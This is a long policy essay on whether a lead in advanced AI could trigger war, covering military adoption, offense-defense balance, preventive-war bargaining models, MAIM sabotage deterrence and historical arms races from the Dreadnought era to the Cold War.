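A better AI model affects a war only if it changes what soldiers and weapons do. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared a force that can't absorb it to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Dumbacher (2025) similarly argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AGI, as an information technology, would have a military effect only once engineers had connected it to something physical, such as a fighter jet or a water plant.

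The time it takes to put a new AI model to use varies widely by domain. Intelligence agencies and hackers can start using one within days. An air force has to test new software before trusting it to fly, and a navy may wait a decade for a new class of ship. A country with a lead of three to nine months could expect to be ahead in hacking and analysis for most of that time, but it would probably lose the lead before it had built a single ship with the new model's help.

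Pruet and colleagues describe what could happen if AI research outran procurement. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, then before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond what the designers had expected by the end of that submarine's life. This would alarm the country that owns the submarines, but it would also be a problem for the country leading in AI, because anything it builds may be obsolete before it is finished.

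A follower could therefore make up for weaker AI by using it sooner. Segal describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, which moves civilian technologies such as AI into the armed forces faster. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country's computers take to be ready after its government decides to use them for a national purpose. A country with five times as many chips as its rival might still have fewer available at the start of a short war if most of its chips were busy serving customers.

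### What a perfect intelligence could not do

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania), Weisiger (2025) doubts that even a perfect intelligence would win easy victories, because armies learn to be unpredictable. If a defender chooses at random which of two equally good roads to guard, even the best possible attacker will run into the guard half the time.

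Even brilliant plans usually depend on luck. In 1940 Germany deceived the French and British about where its main attack would come, and sent its tanks through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had noticed sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but that the plan could still have failed.

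Weisiger thinks cyberattack is where AGI is most likely to outdo humans, but adds that it would have no reliable way into a system that is physically cut off from other networks. Isolation does make an attack slow and uncertain, but the Stuxnet virus still reached Iran's isolated centrifuges, probably on a USB drive. Russia's record in Ukraine is better evidence that cyberattacks have limits, because Russia has had strong reasons to use its full cyber arsenal and has not disabled Ukrainian society.

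Weisiger argues that any system that gives one side an advantage on the battlefield becomes a prime target for the other. An army using AGI would keep losing drones and sensors, so factories and supply lines would limit what it could do. But a lead in one domain can strengthen another. A country whose AI had also made its factories several times more productive could replace its losses much more easily, so production and supply might mainly constrain its rival.

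Weisiger accepts that a modern army can crush one that is unprepared for modern war, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003, but expects AGI to give a much smaller advantage over an advanced army without it. Winning battles may not be enough to control a country. Despite its military power, the United States could not impose the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan. People who suspected that a conqueror's messages were AI propaganda might resist harder. The threat of nuclear retaliation would also protect a great power's most important interests.

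### Does AI favour attack or defence?

A small lead matters more if attacking is easier than defending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that which is easier can depend on how much both sides invest. Even if the two sides always spend the same amount, more investment may first help the attacker and later the defender.

Their examples include land invasion. If both armies are small, the defender can't cover the whole border, so the attacker can march through a gap. If both are ten times larger, the defender can hold a continuous line with reserves behind it.

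Software can work in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find any given one. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50 per cent, then falls to 9 at 90 per cent and about 1 at 99 per cent.

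A lead also matters less when both sides can find nearly all the flaws in the defender's systems. If the two sides search independently, an attacker that finds 50 per cent of the flaws against a defender that finds 10 per cent can use 45 per cent of them. If the attacker finds 99 per cent and the defender 90 per cent, the attacker can use about 10 per cent. That may still be plenty, since one serious flaw can be enough. But if AI brings both sides close to finding every flaw, a rival a few months behind could become safer than it is now, even though the leader's AI has improved more.

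The defender also has to repair each flaw on every computer that has it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on the Firefox browser from its published security fixes before users had received the update. The defender had already found these flaws, but an attacker could still exploit them during the delay. For old military equipment that engineers rarely update, the delay could last years.

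### Evidence from Ukraine's drone war

In Ukraine, drones have made it very hard to take ground from a prepared defender. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank worth millions, and an army on the offensive has to bring its tanks and soldiers into the open, where drones can find them. Some writers conclude from such strikes that drones have made attack stronger than defence, but a strike on an advancing tank helps the defender. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even more dangerous to approach.

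Ukraine's successful surprise offensives fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument quite well. Its forces attacked where the Russian line was thin, breaking through near Kharkiv in 2022 and entering Russia's Kursk region in 2024. At sea, Ukraine had almost no warships but used drones and missiles to drive much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea, though it could not control those waters itself.

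Neither side has kept a technical advantage for long. When jamming began to cut the radio links to drones, both armies flew drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. Nets over roads can stop these drones too, and they need no advanced technology.

The war in Ukraine is weaker evidence about how long a large AI lead would last. Russia and Ukraine use similar drones, capture each other's equipment and buy many parts from the same foreign suppliers, so copying is unusually easy. People also design most of the countermeasures, which takes weeks or months. A country whose AI redesigned its drones every night might stay ahead of a rival that needed a month, if its factories could build each new version by morning.

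## Would fear of a rival's AI lead start a war?

A state that expects its rival to pull far ahead in AI has a reason to attack before that happens. This would be a preventive war, unlike a pre-emptive strike, which a state makes because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The leader in AI could therefore provoke a preventive war without preparing to attack anyone. It could also start one itself to stop others from catching up. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* considers the temptation to use force both to secure the advantages of AGI and to deny them to a rival.

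### Why a promise may not be enough

Fearon's 1995 article describes how a commitment problem can make a bargain fail when the balance of power is about to shift. The rising state may offer its rival a fair share of whatever they are disputing, but it cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain. It will later be strong enough to take that share back, and no court or police force could stop it.

The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that such bargains can fail even if both sides fully know each other's strength and motives. Better forecasts from AI would therefore not solve the problem, and might make the coming shift easier to see. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers tend to start major wars when they are still strong but expect a steep decline. One of his main cases is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would be too strong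 within a few years. Historians still disagree about how much that fear contributed to the war.

A simple condition shows when a declining state would fight. Let *p* be its chance of winning a war today and *q* its chance later. The total value at stake, now and in the future, is 1, and *d* is the future part. Fighting reduces the state's payoff by *c*.

If the state fights now, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it doesn't, the most its rival can credibly offer is everything at stake in the present, worth 1 − *d*, because the rival can hand that over at once. The rival's promises about the future are worth only about what the declining state could later win by force, which is *dq*. The state therefore fights if

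*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *dq*

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and nine tenths of the stake lies in the future. Peace is then worth 0.19 of the stake, made up of the present tenth and a 0.1 chance at the rest. The state fights only if its losses from fighting would be less than 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31, or 31 per cent of everything at stake. If its chance will fall only to 0.4, the limit is 0.04. Even if its chance will fall to zero, the limit is only 0.4.

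### What nuclear weapons do to the calculation

The damage from a nuclear war could easily exceed the value of almost anything two governments might be disputing. If the damage were three times the value of the stake, *c* would be 3, nearly ten times the limit of 0.31. One way to avoid that damage is to disarm the rival first, but even a large AI lead might not make that possible. In this case, the state that fears decline is also behind in AI, so it is less likely than its rival to have that option.

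A government might still fight if it thought losing the AI race would be as bad as being destroyed, because the stake would then be much larger. If it considered permanent domination ten times worse than an ordinary defeat, the damage from the same nuclear war would equal only 0.3 of the stake, just under the limit.

It might also choose an attack that would probably not lead to nuclear war. If an attack was certain to stop the rival's AI programme, a government could accept about a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war with a loss of 3, since 10 per cent of 3 is 0.3. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the programme, the benefit would halve and the acceptable risk would fall to about 5 per cent. Governments have taken risks of this size. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

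*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Cuban missile crisis as a reason not to rule out preventive war, but also gives several reasons to doubt that one would happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as training software.

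Rendall and colleagues think war would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. METR has already found that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, so the doubts about policymakers are less reassuring than they would have been a few years ago. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate with China from a clear lead assumes that China would not attack before then.

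### The strikes that Washington decided against

American leaders faced a similar choice when the Soviet Union and China were developing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A year later the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from the spring of 1950, had already considered and rejected preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

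The idea of preventive war came back as the Soviet Union began to build hydrogen bombs. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, suggested that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war. By the end of that year Eisenhower's official policy ruled out preventive war.

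In the early 1960s the United States considered a narrower target, China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage, but a State Department analyst concluded in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify a risky attack. President Johnson's senior advisers decided that September against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used enriched uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plant would have missed the source of its fuel.

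These decisions fit the condition for preventive war quite well. A war with the Soviet Union would have brought extremely heavy losses even before it had many nuclear weapons, and a few Chinese bombs would have reduced American power only slightly. States have been much more willing to attack the nuclear programmes of countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025.

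However, American leaders in the 1950s expected to keep a large nuclear arsenal even after a Soviet one had made them vulnerable. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to make its own arsenal useless would face a much greater loss, and the Cold War gives little evidence of what it would do.

### Threatening sabotage instead of war

A state might prevent a dangerous AI lead by attacking only its rival's AI programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed basing deterrence on this threat. They expected any great power to threaten sabotage if it saw a rival trying to build superintelligence alone. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. MAIM might avoid the commitment problem, because neither side would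 have to trust the other with overwhelming power if neither could acquire it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is realistic. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that would be difficult to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could begin with minor disruption and move to more severe attacks if the rival continued. It would also say in advance which projects it considered intolerable. Their main example of such a project is a large number of AI systems designing their successors without human researchers.

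Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliate afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. The risk of disruption could deter a government even if nobody could prove who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether either would dare to attack the other's data centres.

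In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into three claims and estimates how likely each is. Delaney assumes that the United States is in the lead and that China is threatening sabotage.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% |
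| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by 10 percentage points would increase the result to 39 per cent. Delaney also notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so the second claim depends partly on the third.

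### Knowing when to act

A state can't sabotage a project in time unless it knows what the project is about to achieve. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, gives the first Soviet nuclear test as an example. American and British aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive particles from the test, yet some senior American officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A superintelligence would probably leave no comparable physical trace, and even its developers might take some time to realise what they had built.

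The threshold may therefore be hidden from both sides. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that companies often can't predict what their own next model will do, and that developers can greatly improve a model after its main training. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge the same systems from intercepted messages and stolen documents. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much progress there had sped up.

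A rival can also advance too gradually to cross a clear line. This year its AI might write most of the code for a new model, next year choose most of the experiments, and the year after that need almost no human help. At each step, the change would look too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast this gradual progress with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable once the missiles are in the air.

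Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has brought the grid down. They also say that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. MIRI considers a much faster transition plausible, and argues that waiting to act until AI research is automated leaves little margin for error even if the transition is slow.

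The reply about ambiguity is persuasive when a government is unsure how its rival would respond to an obvious attack, but less so when the rival may not notice what the government is doing. A country can be vague about which cyberattacks would make it retaliate because it would notice if an attack cut off its electricity.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use the threat of sabotage to get them. MIRI finds this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state might avoid this problem by threatening targets it could already see, such as ordinary data centres or even facilities unrelated to AI. But the threat would then cover many harmless projects, and the other government would have good reason to treat it as blackmail.

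### Whether sabotage would stop a determined rival

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a large AI programme. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even the successful Stuxnet attack probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A large AI programme may use several kinds of hardware run by different organisations, so one piece of malware is unlikely to disable all of it. In the war games the MIRI author had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development.

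If a delay isn't enough, the attacker has to repeat the sabotage or escalate. Delaney lists possible steps ranging from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across a continent. Suppose each round of sabotage delays the rival by six months and has a 2 per cent chance of starting a major war. Ten rounds would delay the rival by five years, but the chance of a major war would be about 18 per cent.

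The leading country could also threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. That would prevent a war, but the threat of sabotage would have failed to stop the leading country.

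Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government threatened with an attack on its programme may as well keep going and hope the attack fails, since stopping would also mean losing the programme. They also worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and describe the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total dominance. In their view, any race to superintelligence would risk premature attacks, and MAIM would reduce that risk by giving states clearer warnings and smaller steps to take before war. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

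This is a reasonable defence of agreeing on warnings in advance, but a weaker claim than the original. A rival that hides its data centres may be preparing to dominate the world, or it may only fear sabotage, and the other side would have trouble telling which. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states could monitor this more easily, but everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

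### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes having a motive for war from deciding to start one. Fear of a rival's AI may give a government a motive, but the government still has to conclude that attacking is a good idea. Mueller looks for ways to persuade governments that it is not.

The leader can reduce the expected benefit of attacking by making an attack less likely to succeed. It can hide or harden its facilities, spread them among allies, and make sure that no single loss would cripple the programme. But an AI programme has many weak points, and protecting them all would be expensive and slow it down. Mueller also notes that a small chance of success may be enough to justify an attack that takes very little to carry out, as some cyberattacks do. Mueller counts striking the rival's offensive weapons first as another way to make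 an attack less likely to succeed, but this could start the war that the leader wanted to avoid.

The United States can also deter attacks on its AI programme by threatening to retaliate. Such threats are most credible against a large missile strike, because no country could launch one anonymously. They are much less useful against sabotage that looks like an accident. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might be happy to see both programmes damaged.

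Finally, the leader can make peace more attractive by sharing technology, allowing more transparency, or deliberately leaving its own AI infrastructure vulnerable. These measures can undermine the other two approaches. A country can't protect its data centres as well as possible and also leave them open to attack to reassure a rival, and shared technology may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore favours measures that work with all three approaches, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

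Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, partly because an all-out race would be dangerous. Mazarr combines resilience with assurances and restraint on both sides in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

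China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, steal what they could, and try to put the technology to use faster than the United States. An attack would then destroy something China hoped to copy. Stealing the technology would be less useful to a country that cannot build competitive AI even with stolen designs. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

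### Can a leader promise restraint?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could make that promise more credible. Their strategy would let the United States develop powerful AI while reassuring its rivals that it would not use its advantage to threaten their survival.

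One method is for the government to bind itself with a promise that would be harmful to break. An American president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But dominating the world might be worth far more than a good reputation, and a country that did so would have less need of one. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government that sincerely intends restraint changes its mind, or loses an election, once domination becomes possible.

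Making trampling technically difficult would be a stronger method. Delaney suggests instructing American AI systems not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. China would need a way to check that every important system, including secret military ones, followed the rule. Washington might be reluctant to let software block its policies.

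Hendrycks and Khoja think that no such assurance would satisfy a government like Russia's. Patell and Guest agree that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it. But a real government would probably be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States was on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it for trampling. That government might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would have to last only until then.

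This uncertainty greatly changes the earlier calculation. If a rival puts each of the three possibilities at 80 per cent and treats them as independent, it sees about a 51 per cent chance that its prospects in a later war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and otherwise expects them to stay the same. The largest loss it would accept to fight now falls from 0.31 to about 0.13, so the nuclear war with a loss of 0.3 of a much larger stake would no longer be worth fighting. If American restraint lowered only the third probability, from 80 to 40 per cent, the limit would fall further, to about 0.04.

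The same calculation works in reverse if the leader exaggerates what its AI can do. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI to a rival that already feels insecure. That may be difficult in the United States, where AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to attract investment. The government has made large claims too, such as President Trump's declaration, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

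## What do past arms races show?

Some arms races have ended in war, some in a treaty, and some when one side stopped trying to keep up. The nuclear race lasted four decades without the superpowers fighting each other. The risk of war has depended less on how fast the sides armed than on how strongly each reacted to the other, and on whether their weapons and plans gave an advantage to moving first.

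### When a race levels off

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and a Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the two equations for an arms race:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly. The cost of its own arms slows it down, an effect Richardson called fatigue, and *a* and *b* measure how much. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which make a country arm regardless of how much its rival has.

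The race settles if *ab* is larger than *kl*. Suppose the cost terms *a* and *b* are both 1, the grievance terms *g* and *h* are both 10, and the reaction terms *k* and *l* are both 0.5. Each country levels off at 20, where its reaction to the rival adds 10, its grievance adds another 10, and cost subtracts 20. If *k* and *l* are 1.2 instead, the reaction always outweighs the cost. With time in years, two countries that start from zero each reach about 86 after five years and 320 after ten, and their levels keep rising. The condition is the same as in Schelling's model of mutual alarm, except that cost now dampens each response.

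If AI made all four coefficients ten times larger, *kl* and *ab* would both be a hundred times larger, and a stable race would stay stable. Pace alone therefore doesn't make a race unstable. But a stable race could become unstable if AI sped up the reactions but not the restraints, for instance if software lets a state respond to a rival's new weapon within a week while its parliament still reviews the budget once a year.

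Smith notes that a third country can also make a race unstable, even if each pair of rivals would be stable on its own. If *k* is 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, two countries level off at 25, but three never level off because each reacts to two rivals, for a combined reaction of 1.2. This is one reason to worry about a race among the United States, Russia and China, even if any two of them could reach a balance on their own.

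Richardson's equations also assume that each extra unit of arms has the same effect as the last. In 1999 the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that new military technologies may have increasing returns, so that the better-armed side gains more from each addition. In such a race, arms can settle at several different levels, and an agreement might move both sides from a high level to a low one. Increasing returns also favour whichever side is ahead, which gives the weaker side a reason to switch to other methods, such as terrorism. AI that helps to build better AI would be an extreme case of increasing returns.

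Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The evidence for them is fairly weak. He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, which grew roughly exponentially, as the equations predict for an unstable race. But spending could grow the same way in two countries that weren't reacting to each other, if their arms manufacturers had good lobbyists. Smith reports that later researchers found only limited signs of stable reactions between rivals. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern better than most from 1962 to 1997, but seem to have stopped fitting it at about the time both became nuclear powers.

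An unstable race need not end in war either. As Smith points out, it could in principle end in bankruptcy, and the equations do not represent a decision to attack.

### The naval race that Germany gave up

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet that could threaten Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted enough battleships to make Britain unwilling to risk a fight. Since 1889, Britain's policy had been to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, a rule about as close to one of Richardson's equations as any government has adopted.

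In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much faster and better armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany a chance to compete on more even terms, and in 1908 it raised its building rate to four large warships a year. The British government panicked in 1909 and eventually agreed to build eight ships, although Winston Churchill later wrote that the Admiralty had asked for only six and the politicians trying to limit spending had offered four.

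Germany could not afford this for long, because it also needed a bigger army. From 1912 it built only two or three large ships a year. Churchill, by then in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany, and in 1913 Tirpitz told the German parliament that this ratio was acceptable. When war began in August 1914, Britain had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany about 17.

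So the race had slackened, with a clear winner, at least two years before the war. Britain entered the war after Germany invaded Belgium, and its decision can be explained without the naval race. The race still did some lasting damage, which shows that a rivalry can outlast the arms race that intensified it. It helped persuade British officials that Germany was their main enemy and gave them a reason to draw closer to France and Russia.

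### The land race of 1912–14

The race on land was speeding up. Germany enlarged its army in 1912 and passed a law in 1913 adding about 136,000 men. France responded that summer by lengthening military service from two years to three. Russia then adopted the Great Programme, which would have added some 470,000 men to its peacetime army by 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways towards Germany.

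The railways mattered at least as much as the soldiers. Before an army could fight, it had to mobilise, which meant calling up its reserves and carrying them to the frontier by train. German planners expected this to take Russia many weeks. They intended to send most of their army against France, win in about six weeks, and then move the troops east. Every new Russian railway line reduced the time Germany would have to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight.

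The German plan also required troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, because the railways they needed ran through it. Other countries could mobilise and then wait, but German mobilisation meant invading a neutral country almost at once. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914. Germany declared war on Russia two days later and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

The land and naval races before 1914 suggest that an arms race is more likely to lead to war when a short delay could mean defeat. This is a narrower claim than that of Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary at the time, who wrote afterwards that great armaments lead inevitably to war. Germany gained little by sending out its fleet a week early, and the naval race ended quietly, but a German general who waited a week might lose the campaign. The land race also fed the fear of Russia that Copeland emphasises.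 Historians still argue over how much the land race mattered compared with the quarrel between Austria and Serbia.

Richardson's equations describe how many weapons each side will build, but not who gains by using them first, so they cannot represent one danger of speed. Two rivals with stable levels of military AI could still be in the position of the general staffs of 1914 if their plans worked only for whoever struck first.

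### A treaty that worked for fourteen years

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan started another naval race. By 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on the navy. That November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap dozens of battleships, some of them half built.

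The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3. France and Italy accepted lower limits. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Inspectors were unnecessary because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

American codebreakers helped to produce the deal. Japan had demanded 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but its government privately telegraphed its delegates that they could accept 60 if they had to. The codebreakers read the telegram, and Hughes held out until Japan gave way. In this small case, one power's ability to anticipate another led to a harder bargain, and the two still avoided war for two decades. It also left some resentment, particularly after the chief codebreaker, Herbert Yardley, published the story in 1931.

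The navies then competed in ships that the treaty had not limited, building heavy cruisers just under the size at which a ship counted as a battleship, until another treaty in 1930 restricted those too. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum weight.

The renewed race did end in war, through a process similar to the commitment problem. In July 1940 Congress approved expanding the American navy by 70 per cent. Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The expected decline gave Japan a strong reason not to wait, though an American oil embargo had also made the choice more urgent.

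### From American monopoly to mutual vulnerability

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and gained surprisingly little from it. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. In June 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal for almost a year. American officials considered preventive strikes more than once in the following years and rejected them.

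In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. An international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have surrendered its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

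Secrecy did not preserve the American lead for long. In 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, drawing on this history, doubts that even security as strict as the project's would keep rival AI teams far behind. The American lead on the hydrogen bomb was shorter. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later.

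Americans then feared a much larger Soviet missile force than existed. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, some official forecasts allowed for hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961 satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In Richardson's terms, it had reacted to a *y*, the Soviet arsenal, far larger than the real one. The corrected estimate did little to reverse the American build-up, and the Soviet Union then had a real force to react to.

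By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 helped preserve this ability. It limited each side to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. The reasoning was that if one side built a large defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it. Limiting defences gave both sides less reason to add missiles.

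The ABM Treaty did not stop the race, though. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers, so both countries put several warheads on each missile. The American arsenal had peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, but the Soviet one kept growing until it reached roughly 40,000 in 1986. The combined total began to fall only under Mikhail Gorbachev, because the political conflict was starting to end and the Soviet economy could no longer bear the cost. The world total has since dropped from about 70,000 to about 12,000, even though the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

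For about twenty years, then, two great powers kept arming even though they were mutually vulnerable. The race ended within a decade of 1980, although someone looking only at that year's warhead counts could have predicted that it would be permanent. Luck played a part as well as stability, since the same years included the false alarm of 1983.

### What the statistics say about arms races and war

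A few famous cases can support almost any theory, so political scientists have tried to count many cases. The debate goes back to 1958, when Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which rivals build more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which they keep introducing new kinds. Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, since they take an ever larger share of each country's resources. In a qualitative race, a new invention lets both sides start again, as the battleship Dreadnought did.

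Huntington also thought quantitative races were more likely than qualitative ones to reach a definite end, whether through war, agreement or victory for one side. AI competition looks mostly qualitative. If he was right, it would be less likely than a battleship race to cause a war, but more likely to drag on.

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing before serious disputes between major powers. Wallace multiplied the two growth rates to get an index that was meant to be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 others.

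Wallace found that 82 per cent of disputes preceded by an arms race became wars, against 4 per cent of other disputes. Critics pointed out that he had split each world war into many pairs of countries, so one war could be counted many times. His arms race index multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth, so it could also be high when one country was arming rapidly and the other hardly at all. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Diehl, 1983) tried to replicate the work with different rules for coding the cases, and found that only 25 per cent of disputes after a mutual build-up became wars. Almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. Richardson had earlier found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

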